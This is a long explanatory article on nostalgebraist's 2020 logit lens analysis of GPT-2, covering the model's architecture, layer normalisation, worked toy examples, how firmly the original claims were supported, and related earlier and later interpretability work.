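# The 2020 logit lens analysis of GPT-2 and how its claims held up

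## What does a reader need to know about GPT-2 first?

The logit lens takes a language model's internal state partway through a computation and turns it into a guess about the next word, using the conversion that the model itself applies only at the end. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist presented it in August 2020 in a LessWrong forum post, *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on GPT-2, a text-predicting model that OpenAI had published the year before. People still cite the post because it showed how to read such a model layer by layer without training anything extra. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a course chapter, call it the first attempt of its kind, though a commenter under the post pointed to a paper from a few months earlier that had used essentially the same technique on another model, BERT.

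An outsider could do the logit lens analysis only because OpenAI had released GPT-2's code and its weights, the numbers set by training. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, which appeared in 2020. GPT-2 comes in four sizes of one design, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists their dimensions. The paper's weight counts were wrong, as OpenAI later acknowledged, so the literature gives two different counts for the same model.

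| Size | Blocks | Numbers in each state | Weights, as first printed | Weights, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 768 | 117 million | 124 million |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 355 million |
| Large | 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 774 million |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million |

The 2020 post deals mostly with the largest GPT-2 model, which it calls GPT-2 1558M. Much of the later work uses the small model, so readers need to know which model a layer number refers to. Block 10 is near the end of the small model but in the first quarter of the largest.

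### From text to vectors

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Radford and colleagues built this vocabulary by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging frequent sequences into new entries, so a common word usually gets a single token while a rare one is split into several. The space before a word is part of its token, so "Hello" at the start of a text is token 15,496 but "Hello" after a space is token 18,435, according to the *GPT-2* documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used software version of the model. The text "Hello world" becomes two tokens, 15,496 and 995.

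Consider the first of them. GPT-2 holds a matrix W, the embedding matrix, with one row for each vocabulary entry and 1,600 columns. To read "Hello" in, the model looks up row 15,496, a list of 1,600 numbers. It then adds a second list of 1,600 numbers that depends only on where the token stands, taken from another table with one row for each of the 1,024 positions that GPT-2 can handle at once. In symbols, for a token t at position i,

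h₀ = W[t] + P[i]

where h₀ is the state before any block has acted and P is the table of positions. Nostalgebraist leaves P out of the post's account except for a footnote, and the simplification does little harm to the argument.

### The 48 blocks

The state next passes through 48 blocks. Each has two parts, an attention part followed by a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the current state and adds the result back to it:

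a = h + attention(norm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(norm(a))

Here h is the state that enters the block and h′ is the state that leaves it. The function "norm" is a layer norm, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a standard range. Inside a block, it rescales only the copy of the state that the attention part or the MLP takes as input. The output of that part is then added to the unscaled state.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream, the term researchers now use. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the parts so far. After the last block of GPT-2 1558M, it is the sum of the embedding and 96 outputs, two from each block. The stream does no processing of its own. What one part writes into it stays there unless a later part cancels it by writing the opposite.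 Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain parts do this to free up space, since many parts compete for a limited number of dimensions.

A state therefore has 1,600 numbers at every depth, as many as a row of W. Each position has 49 states, counting the embedding, and there are two ways to number them. Nostalgebraist numbers the blocks from 0 to 47. Hugging Face's software returns a list with the embedding as item 0, so the output of the post's layer 0 is item 1. Confusing the two shifts every result by one block, which matters most in the earliest layers, where the post makes its boldest claim.

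Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. Each block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that each have their own weights, and adds all the results to the stream. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. GPT-2 enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus ten billion before the conversion, which gives that position a weight of zero. In "Hello world", the state at "Hello" can draw only on itself, while the state at " world" can draw on both.

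During training, the model receives a whole passage at once, so the correct next token for position i is already in the input at position i + 1. If position i could use that token, the model could simply copy it and would not learn to predict it.

The MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform what attention has brought to a position but cannot move information in from other positions. It expands the position's 1,600 numbers to 6,400, applies a smooth non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to 1,600.

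### From vector back to token

After the last block, GPT-2 applies one more layer norm, the final layer norm, this time to the state itself. It subtracts the mean of the state's 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Radford and colleagues mention this norm in half a sentence, as one of a few changes from the previous model, and nostalgebraist's outline of GPT-2's structure omits it. It matters because anyone who applies "the same last step" to a middle layer must decide whether that step includes the norm.

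The model then compares the normalised state with every row of W by taking the dot product, that is, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. This is the unembedding. It yields 50,257 scores, one for each vocabulary entry, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total:

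logit(k) = W[k] · norm(h₄₈)

p(k) = exp(logit(k)) / Σ exp(logit(j)), with the sum running over every token j

Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits carry any meaning.

The W in the first line is the same W that read the token in, an arrangement known as tied weights. A commenter under the 2020 post doubted this because Hugging Face's code gives the output matrix its own name. Nostalgebraist replied that OpenAI's original code defines the matrix once and uses it twice, and that the paper on GPT-2's predecessor has it twice in one equation. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, does write the path from input to output in three lines, with the embedding matrix in the first and its transpose in the last. Hugging Face's documentation also lists tying as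 the default setting. The parameter count is further evidence, since W alone holds about 80 million numbers and the matrices of the largest GPT-2 add up to 1,558 million only if W is counted once. A separate output matrix would bring the total to 1,638 million. Because the weights are tied, one can score any state against the input token as easily as against candidates for the next token.

The state at position i starts as the embedding of token i and must end as a prediction of token i+1. In "Hello world", the state at the first position starts from row 15,496 of the embedding matrix, the row for "Hello", and after 48 blocks it should give a high logit to token 995, " world". The model uses row 995 both to start the state at the second position and to score the final state at the first.

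GPT-2 makes N predictions for a passage of N tokens, and the last is for a token that is not yet there. Only that last prediction is used when GPT-2 generates text, but training uses all of them. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and training adjusts the weights to lower the total. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web documents, which they collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes the objective as simply predicting the next word.

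The training penalty applies only to the output of the last block, so the states after earlier blocks, such as block 12 or block 33, don't have to resemble a prediction or anything else a person could read. They only have to be useful to the blocks above them, which is why it was an open question in 2020 what decoding them would show.

### Three ways to compare two guesses

Decoding a middle state gives a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens, as does the model's real output. The 2020 post uses three measures of how close these two sets of probabilities are. A made-up example with four tokens shows how they work. Suppose the text so far is "Hello", the vocabulary contains only the four words below, and we have decoded both the final state and a state from the middle of the network.

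| Next token | Final logit | Final probability | Middle logit | Middle probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| world | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| there | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| again | 0 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| kitty | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Raising e to each of the four final logits gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, and dividing each number by 8 gives the third column.

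The top guess is the token with the highest probability. It is "again" at the middle layer and "world" at the final layer, so the middle layer is wrong by this measure. The top guess is easy to read off a chart, but it leaves out every lower-ranked token.

A token's rank is its position in the middle layer's list, with 1 for the top. nostalgebraist plots the rank of the token that GPT-2 finally puts first, whether or not the text really continued that way. If that final choice is wrong, a middle layer that makes the same mistake still gives it rank 1. In the example, the final choice is "world", which has rank 2 in the middle layer. Rank ignores the size of the gaps between probabilities, so "world" would still have rank 2 if its probability there were 0.49 or 0.13. With the real vocabulary, even rank 100 is in the top 0.2% of tokens.

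The third measure, KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), takes in the whole distribution. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · log₂( p(k) / q(k) )

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the value is the average number of extra bits one spends on encoding tokens drawn from p with a code designed for q. Taking the final distribution as p and the middle one as q, the four tokens contribute

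0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × (−2) + 0.125 × 0 = 0.5 bits.

Swapping the two gives

0.25 × (−1) + 0.125 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.625 bits.

The two sums compare the same distributions but give different results because each sum weights the disagreements by the first distribution's probabilities. The second sum gives "again" a weight of 0.5, and the distributions disagree most on "again".

The difference grows when one distribution puts nearly all its probability on one word. If one distribution gives "world" 0.9997 and three other words 0.0001 each, and another gives all four words 0.25, the divergence is about 2 bits with the concentrated distribution first. It is about 8 bits with the even one first, because three quarters of the weight then falls on words to which the concentrated distribution gives almost no probability. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing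 which distribution came first. Nostalgebraist's main plots put the final output first and the layer second.

KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. It is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and its values can't be added up along a path from the first layer to the last. Nostalgebraist had at first pictured the model's progress through its layers as such a path. After a commenter, Gurkenglas, raised the problem, nostalgebraist added an addendum that called this picture misleading and repeated the comparison with the input token as the first argument.

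## How does the logit lens turn a middle layer into a guess?

The logit lens depends on the fact that GPT-2's final state is a sum. Write hₗ for the state at some position after l blocks, so that h₀ is the embedding and, in the largest model, h₄₈ is the final state. (The output of the 2020 post's layer 11 is h₁₂ in this numbering.) Write uₗ for everything that the l-th block adds, attention output and MLP output together. Then, at any depth l,

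h₄₈ = hₗ + uₗ₊₁ + … + u₄₈

and the score that GPT-2 gives to token k is

logit(k) = W[k] · norm(hₗ + uₗ₊₁ + … + u₄₈)

The logit lens sets all the later updates to zero and keeps the rest:

lensₗ(k) = W[k] · norm(hₗ)

Softmax then gives the probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the method this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and classify it as early exiting, which means leaving the network before the last block. At l = 48, all the blocks have run, so the lens gives GPT-2's real output. At l = 0, it compares the embedding of the input token with every row of W.

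Some models, unlike GPT-2, normalise the stream itself after each addition. Their final state is therefore not a plain sum of updates, and Belrose and colleagues note that the lens suits GPT-2's design better.

At h₁₂, the lens skips the remaining 36 blocks, which would have computed their updates from h₁₂ and from the states at earlier positions. It gives the prediction that GPT-2 would produce if those blocks added nothing, so it does not estimate the effect of their updates.

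### A model small enough to work by hand

Take an invented model with four tokens, three numbers in each state and two blocks. Positions play no role in it, and its norm only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. W has these rows:

| Token | Row of W |
|---|---|
| Hello | (2, 0, 0) |
| world | (0, 2, 0) |
| there | (0, 0, 2) |
| again | (0, 1, 1) |

The input is "Hello", so h₀ is (2, 0, 0). Suppose the first block adds (−2, 1, 2) and the second adds (0, 2, −1). The state after the first block is h₁ = (0, 1, 2), and the final state is h₂ = (0, 3, 1).

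To decode h₁, subtract its mean, which is 1, to get (−1, 0, 1). The standard deviation is √(2/3), or 0.816, and dividing by it gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The dot products with the four rows are −2.45 for "Hello", 0 for "world", 2.45 for "there" and 1.22 for "again". Raising e to each gives 0.09, 1, 11.58 and 3.40, which add up to 16.07, so "there" gets 11.58 / 16.07 = 0.72. The same steps for all three states give this table:

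| State | After the norm | Hello | world | there | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ = (2, 0, 0) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | 0.959 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| h₁ = (0, 1, 2) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.721 | 0.212 |
| h₂ = (0, 3, 1) | (−1.07, 1.34, −0.27) | 0.007 | 0.800 | 0.032 | 0.161 |

The bottom row is the model's real output, and the two rows above it are lens readings. Before any block has acted, the top guess is the input token. After the first block, the top guess is "there", and "world", the model's final top guess, ranks third. The KL divergence between the final output (as first argument) and each row falls from 5.3 bits at h₀ to 2.7 bits at h₁ and zero in the bottom row.

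### Which normalisation?

GPT-2's norm has a fixed half and a learned half, and published descriptions of the lens differ over whether to include the learned half. In full,

norm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the state's mean and standard deviation, γ (the gain) and β (the bias) hold the learned factors and offsets, and ⊙ means number-by-number multiplication. OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, starts training with every factor at 1 and every offset at 0, so any difference between the two versions of the lens comes from what training did to γ and β.

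A note in the 2020 post says that its activations are block outputs "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation". The learned transformation is γ and β, so on a plain reading the post decoded with the fixed half alone:

W[k] · (hₗ − μ) / σ

The fixed half of layer norm is the same function throughout GPT-2, so it doesn't matter which norm supplied these numbers. Belrose and colleagues apply the whole final layer norm, including γ and β. The LessWrong post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes the lens the same way.

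The derivation supports using the whole norm, including γ and β, because only that version reproduces GPT-2's real output at h₄₈. If the post's decoder left them out at the top layer too, the "final" row of its plots is close to GPT-2's output but not identical.

The gain stretches some of the 1,600 dimensions and shrinks others, which can reorder the tokens. The bias adds the same 50,257 scores to every reading, whatever the layer, position or text. The web page *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* shows this by multiplying out the formula, which splits the lens into a term that depends on the state and a term W[k] · β that doesn't. In GPT-2, the bias scores partly reflect how common each word is.

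In the toy model, let β be (0, 1.5, 0). This adds 3 to the logit of "world" and 1.5 to that of "again". Without the bias, the top token for h₁ is "there", with a logit of 2.45 against 0 for "world". With the bias, the top token is "world", with a logit of 3. A reader of the second chart would conclude that the first block had already produced the answer, although h₁ is the same in both cases.

For this reason, the page on the bias proposes a third version, which keeps γ but leaves out β, for learning what a middle state represents. Which version to use depends on the question. Measuring how far a layer is from GPT-2's output requires the whole norm, but someone studying what a particular state contributes has good reason to remove a term that is the same for all states. Early-layer guesses from the 2020 plots and from later papers can therefore differ even for the same model and text.

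### Linear only after a division

The 2020 post opens with the claim that GPT's predictions are a linear function of the activations in its final layer. The logits are linear in the normalised state, but they are linear in the state itself only if σ is held fixed. If they were linear without that condition, doubling the state would double them. In the toy model, doubling h₂ to (0, 6, 2) also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised state and the logits don't change. The probabilities are not linear in either case, because softmax comes after the logits.

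This matters most when splitting a logit into the shares of separate blocks. Researchers usually do this by keeping the σ of the final state and applying it to each update on its own. In the toy model, σ at h₂ is 1.247, and this method gives the second block a share of −2.14 in the logit of "there". Removing the second block's update and normalising again raises that logit from −0.53 to 2.45, so by this measure the block lowered it by 2.98 rather than 2.14. The two figures differ because removing the update also changes σ, from 1.247 to 0.816.

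The gap is large in the real model too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two calculations for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The fixed-σ estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then briefly retrained all four sizes of GPT-2 while replacing each σ with a constant, and the error in the resulting small model was zero. The replacement reduced accuracy only slightly on most text, though the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The original GPT-2 is therefore not linear in its final state, but a briefly retrained version can be.

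This error arises when someone subtracts one layer's logit lens reading from the next and treats the difference as the contribution of the block between them. A reading of a whole state does not contain the error, because the lens computes a new σ for each state.

Nostalgebraist made a second slip in a comment under the post, writing that layer norm scales the activations to mean 0 and "L2 norm 1", or length 1. OpenAI's code scales them to a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the 1,600 numbers then average 1 and add up to 1,600, so the vector has length √1,600 = 40 before the gain and bias are applied. In the small model, with 768 numbers, the length is about 28.

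Anyone who rebuilt the lens from the comment would get logits 40 times too small. If the correct logits of two tokens differ by 8, one token is about 3,000 times as probable as the other. Dividing the logits by 40 reduces the difference to 0.2 and the ratio to only 1.2. Without the bias, the tokens would keep their ranking, but the probabilities would be nearly uniform and the KL figures meaningless. With the bias, even the ranking could change, because the fixed scores W[k] · β would outweigh the shrunken contribution from the state.

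### Keeping the last block

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a new notebook to the post. It applied the lens to models of between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and it looked inside each block at the separate contributions of the attention part and the MLP. It also introduced another decoder, which nostalgebraist said helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues explain that the reason was GPT-Neo, a family of models from which the plain lens extracted nothing useful. They write the new decoder as

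W[k] · norm(hₗ + F(hₗ))

where F is the update that the model's last block computes from whatever state it receives. The decoder thus skips the blocks between l and the last one, then runs the last block on the middle state.

F(hₗ) differs from u₄₈, the last block's response to h₄₇, because the block receives a state from a much earlier layer, of a kind it may never have received in training. The last block also contains attention, so the decoded guess for one position depends on the middle states at earlier positions as well. At h₄₇ the decoder skips nothing and reproduces the model's output exactly, whatever h₄₇ contains, so agreement at that layer provides no evidence.

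Part of a guess may also come from the extra block rather than from the state being decoded. If the last block always turns a certain kind of vector into a plausible word, the chart will show plausible words at early layers. Even so, Belrose and colleagues considered the variant only a partial success. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They thought the plain form worked reasonably well for GPT-2, and they left the last block out of the decoder when testing that model.

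### What the method needs, and what it leaves out

The plain lens needs the model's weights and one ordinary run over a text. Goswami and Bompilwar contrast it with probing, where a researcher trains a separate classifier for each layer on examples labelled with, say, parts of speech, and where the result may reflect the labels more than the task the model was trained for. The lens requires no training or labels. The example on the PyPI page for the *transformer-utils* software package loads the largest GPT-2, feeds it two sentences and plots the readings with a single command.

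Decoding one layer's state takes about 80 million multiplications, one for each number in W, so decoding all 48 layers takes roughly two and a half times as many multiplications as running GPT-2 itself.

Because the last step is a softmax, the lens returns a probability distribution for any vector, even one made of random numbers. In the toy model, the first block wrote (−2, 1, 2). This might have been an intermediate result for use only by the second block, but the lens still gave "there" a probability of 72%. A confident reading therefore doesn't prove that the layer holds a guess. Judging that requires checking whether the readings make sense across many texts and how they relate to the final output.

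Replacing the later updates with zero is also arbitrary. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later blocks' average update is far from zero, the model may have come to rely on that average as a constant. Leaving it out gives the final norm a state unlike any it normally receives, so the result can be nonsense even when the middle state contains a lot of useful information. For each layer, their tuned lens learns a replacement for the missing constant and a change of coordinates.

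The plain lens doesn't correct for differences between blocks, so it assumes that a direction in the state means the same thing at block 5 as at block 48. The states are the same size at every block, so each can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix, but that doesn't guarantee that their directions have the same meaning.

The logit lens outputs only scores for the next token. A state may also carry the grammatical role of the current word, or something that a later position will need, and the lens has no separate output for either. Little of this information is lost in the full list of 50,257 logits. The fixed half of the norm removes only the state's mean and overall length, and everything else can be recovered from the logits if the columns of W are linearly independent. But a chart shows only the top guess or one token's rank, which isn't enough to reconstruct the state.

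The lens also reads the states without changing them. If h₃₀ decodes to "world", that result comes from h₃₀ and W, and later blocks may or may not use that part of the state. To find out, a researcher has to alter the state and check whether the output changes.

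## What did the 2020 post show, and on how much evidence?

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 1558M, using the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The model could not have memorised the abstract, which came out in 2020, after GPT-2's training had ended. The main charts in *interpreting GPT* cover a segment from the middle of the abstract, split into two runs of ten tokens. The input also included all the text before the segment, but the charts leave out the readings for that text.

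Each chart is a grid with one column per token. The token GPT-2 read is at the bottom of the column, and the token that actually came next is at the top. The rows are layers, and nostalgebraist plotted only every other one to save space. The two runs give roughly 500 readings in total, all from twenty positions in one passage.

### The same twenty tokens, charted three ways

One chart shows each layer's top guess in a cell and outlines the cell if the guess matches GPT-2's final one. After "an aut", early layers guess "oreceptor", as in the biology term "autoreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive". Both could describe a large language model, though only "enormous" can follow "an". After "We train GPT-3", one guess is "000". Nostalgebraist commented that such early guesses are generally wrong but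 often sensible in some way.

After "model with 175", an early layer predicts "million" and the final layer predicts a comma, but the abstract has "billion". The comma is reasonable, since it could continue a number like 175,000, but "million" was arguably closer to the correct word. The charts measure how close each layer is to GPT-2's final prediction, which may be wrong.

The colour of a cell shows the logit of its top guess. Nostalgebraist observed that these logits tend to rise steadily as the model converges on a good guess. A rising top logit doesn't prove rising confidence, because only differences between logits matter and the other tokens' logits may have risen as well.

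Another chart shows the rank of GPT-2's final top guess at each layer. Nostalgebraist concluded from it that uncertainty has usually fallen drastically by the middle layers, even if the order of the top candidates is still wrong. But rank ignores how large the probabilities are, so it can't show that uncertainty has fallen. The colour scale also stops at rank 100, so a token in 101st place looks the same as one in 50,000th.

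The KL divergence charts compare each layer's whole distribution with the final one. nostalgebraist added an extra row for the embedding, which is very far from the final output. The divergence drops sharply across the first block, which was nostalgebraist's original evidence for input discarding, and then declines much more smoothly. The colour scale stops at 30, but nostalgebraist later noted that some values were much higher.

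The lens reproduces the final output exactly or almost exactly at the last layer, so some convergence is guaranteed in all these charts. The post showed that the agreement often begins well before the last layer.

Nostalgebraist summed up the trend from early to late layers as three phases:

1. nonsense, which appears only sometimes and only in very early layers;
2. shallow guesses, meaning words of the right part of speech or register;
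3. better guesses.

According to the post, some of these phases are sometimes absent. It gives no layer numbers for the boundaries and no rule for telling a shallow guess from a better one. The scheme is hard to refute because it fits positions that start with nonsense as well as those that start with a good guess, so it is best read as a description of what nostalgebraist saw.

### What nostalgebraist claimed, and how firmly

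The post's overview mixes observations with guesses about how GPT-2 works, and nostalgebraist worded them with different degrees of confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | Support in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Middle states make sense when decoded | Firm: "The answer is yes" | Charts for a few texts |
| The readings converge gradually on the final output and come close to it early | Firm, but "often" rather than always | Rank and KL charts for the same texts |
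| GPT-2 has a fairly good guess somewhere in the middle, and later layers refine the guesses in light of one another | Firm on the guess; the later layers only "seem to be" refining | The same charts, with no test of what later layers use |
| Guesses go from nonsense to shallow to better | A "general trend" with exceptions | Nostalgebraist's reading of the charts |
| GPT-2 converts the input token at once into something very different | "Apparently", and softer after the addendum | Comparisons with the final output, then with the input |
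| GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space" | "More speculatively" | Inference from the other claims |
| There may be a better way to sample text from GPT models | "I think this might suggest" | None |

Nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", and expected the states to hold other information that logits over tokens would not reveal.

Nostalgebraist largely backed away from the claim about sampling in the post's comments. The explanation given there was that late layers hold something close to the model's own guess about the next token, even when that guess was wrong. Nostalgebraist proposed replacing those late states with the embedding of the token that actually came next, or blending the two, so that later positions could see what had happened. On reflection, nostalgebraist noted that GPT-2 handles such cases well anyway and that it was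 premature to assume it needed the help.

### How much twenty positions can support

A few passages, or even one clear chart, are enough to show that the middle layers of GPT-2 can decode to readable guesses rather than just noise. Memorised text can't explain the post's chart of the GPT-3 abstract, because the abstract is newer than GPT-2.

The post uses words like "often", "in most cases" and "general trend", but it reports no averages over a corpus to support these claims about frequency. Even if all twenty positions had behaved exactly as described and were independent random draws from ordinary text, exceptions could still make up about 14% of all tokens at the 95% confidence level. The real sample is weaker evidence than that, because the twenty positions are neighbours in one abstract that nostalgebraist chose. The post's other examples also include exceptions. In a sentence that repeats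 the word "plasma", the right guess appears only in the last layers, and in a text that repeats itself at length, the lower half of the network shows no sign of the pattern.

The charts also lack a baseline. Nostalgebraist didn't decode random vectors or the states of an untrained GPT-2, so we can't tell how many sensible-looking words would turn up by chance. Nostalgebraist also both picked the examples and judged whether they were sensible, and was lenient about "massive" after "an". Nostalgebraist does acknowledge that very early guesses are "just as often" odd words such as "Garland".

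The claim that later layers refine guesses in light of one another is causal, and nostalgebraist ran no interventions to test it.

However, nostalgebraist published a notebook that let readers run the analysis on their own text, which is more than many formal papers of the time offered. A commenter later reported that changes in Hugging Face's software were causing problems for the notebook, but the method is simple enough to rebuild. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) contains a similar demonstration on GPT-2 with internet text, in which the correct next token also forms at roughly the middle layers and later layers raise its probability.

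### Earlier work

Nostalgebraist introduced the result as an observation "which I have not seen made elsewhere". That was fair for next-token predictions inside GPT-2, but researchers had already used most of the ingredients.

Under the post, the writer gwern linked *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, a layer visualisation of GPT-2 Small from the OpenAI Scholars Program. *Looking for Grammar* froze the model and trained separate linear classifiers on the embedding and on the output of each of the 12 blocks. One set of classifiers, trained on 333,427 labelled sentences, had to name each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and did best after block 5. When the author shifted the labels so that the classifiers had to name the next word's role, the best result moved to block 8. The author took this as evidence that the first half of the network works more on the incoming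 tokens and the second half on the outgoing ones.

This result already showed GPT-2 moving from the current token to the next one over successive blocks, but it covered only grammatical categories, not actual words, and depended on training and labels. It also fits poorly with the idea that the input vanishes after one block, because the role of the current word was still easy to extract at block 5.

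Similar work existed for BERT, a model that sees a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in masked words. Van Aken and Löser (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions*, used probing tasks on BERT's hidden states and found phases that resemble the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline. They argued that earlier research had focused on attention weights and that hidden states were equally valuable. Nostalgebraist made a similar complaint the next year.

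Engineers had already used early exiting to save time by stopping at an early layer when its prediction is confident enough. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists image-recognition papers on this idea from 2015 onwards. *DeeBERT* (2020), published four months before the post, adds trained classifiers between BERT's layers and cuts running time by up to about 40% with little loss of quality. These systems needed extra trained parts, and their designers cared more about speed than about explaining what the layers contained.

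Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, came closer to nostalgebraist's purpose. They studied image classifiers in which, as in GPT-2, each block adds its output to a running state. They placed a classifier after each block in the last stage of each network and saw accuracy rise very gradually. For images on which a probability change of less than 10% would flip the prediction, they applied the network's own final classifier after each of the last five blocks. Often the next block corrected the mistake. They also removed single blocks, a kind of intervention the 2020 post lacks. In two of their four networks, losing one of the first blocks was catastrophic, while losing most of the later blocks changed little.

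The nearest precedent for the method is a paper that a commenter raised, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers* (2020). Kao, Wu and colleagues fed every hidden layer of BERT into the model's own output layer, with no training, seven months before nostalgebraist did the same with GPT-2. On three standard datasets, the middle layers of most of the models gave back the token at the same position more than 80% of the time, though BERT-large was an exception. From layer 8 of BERT they recovered the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" word for word.

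Nearly the same method gave opposite results. BERT's middle layers decode to the input sentence, while GPT-2's seldom do. Training explains at least part of the difference, since BERT learns to produce the token at its own position and GPT-2 learns to produce the next one. Kao and colleagues had better measurements, but their result did not show how a prediction forms. Nostalgebraist applied the method to a next-token model, found that its middle layers hold guesses at the next token, and made a chart that lets readers follow those guesses.

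### From forum post to standard citation

A few months later, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported a related finding in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied the feed-forward layers of language models and found that these layers' outputs induce distributions over the vocabulary, which the residual connections help refine layer by layer into the final output. Alammar (2021), in *Finding the Words to Say*, an illustrated article on hidden states, referred readers to nostalgebraist's post for more ways to examine such charts.

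The posts that LessWrong lists as linking to *interpreting GPT* date from September 2020 to July 2026. One commenter guessed, without statistics, that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens and says it was adopted quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a section on the lens, with a footnote citing the forum post.

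Some researchers kept using the plain lens after trained versions appeared. *VISIT* (2023) studied the model's interim hypotheses, so a closer match to the final output was no advantage. It also needed to examine smaller components, and the trained versions worked only on the states between blocks. The toolkit *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) extends the lens to newer models and applies it at four points in each block. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens to find the layer at which models counting the characters in a word suppress the correct answer.

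*PatchLens* (2026) reports that the grid of layers and positions has become the usual way to present the results, and warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Other recent users of the lens are more cautious than the post was. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where the output is legible, and treats a reading as a sign that information can be decoded, not as evidence of causation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the lens "fundamentally correlational".

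Later papers have changed some details of the post. Barez and colleagues and *Unboxing the Black Box* both define the lens as the unembedding matrix times the middle state, without normalisation. That formula would not reproduce GPT-2's output even at the last layer. Later papers also differ in how much of nostalgebraist's hedging they keep. Barez and colleagues keep a version of it, writing that later layers narrow the predictions "though exceptions exist". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a move from vague clusters of meaning to specific tokens and notes that early layers may be noisy, but it omits nostalgebraist's remark that some phases may be missing.

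## Why can GPT-2's middle layers be read this way at all?

A thought experiment in *interpreting GPT* shows how the lens could have failed on GPT-2. It describes a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first applies a fixed rotation to the state it receives. The rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it loses no information, and later layers can adjust for it. But the rows of W don't rotate with the state, so the state's dot products with W no longer give sensible scores.

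In the toy model, the state after the first block is (0, 1, 2), and the lens gives "there" 72%. A rotation that moves each number one place to the right, and the last to the front, turns this state into (2, 0, 1), and the lens then gives "Hello" 89%. If the second block adds (−2, 3, 0) instead of (0, 2, −1), the final state is still (0, 3, 1). The original and rotated models therefore give the same output for this input but different lens readings after the first block.

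Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so the lens would give the same results if W and every block used the same rotated coordinates. The lens needs the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the last layer, but it doesn't matter which coordinates those are.

### What a rotation costs a residual block

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its states, and the first is the residual connection. A block returns x + f(x), where f is the learned part. To leave the state as it is, f only has to return zero. To turn x into Rx, where R is a rotation, f has to return

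Rx − x = (R − I)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A network that returned f(x) alone would have to learn either Rx or x from scratch, and neither would be the natural default. When a commenter asked why a dimension should mean the same thing at different layers, the reply was simply that the model has residual connections.

A random rotation R in 1,600 dimensions sends a state x to a vector almost perpendicular to it, so the update (R − I)x is about 1.4 times as long as x. Across different states, these updates also span nearly every direction. An MLP can write in no more independent directions than it has units, so the rotation would need at least 1,600 or so of its 6,400 units. Each block also works from a normalised copy of the state, which is the same for x and 2x, while (R − I)x doubles when x does. GPT-2's blocks therefore couldn't rotate states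 of different lengths exactly, even with that many units.

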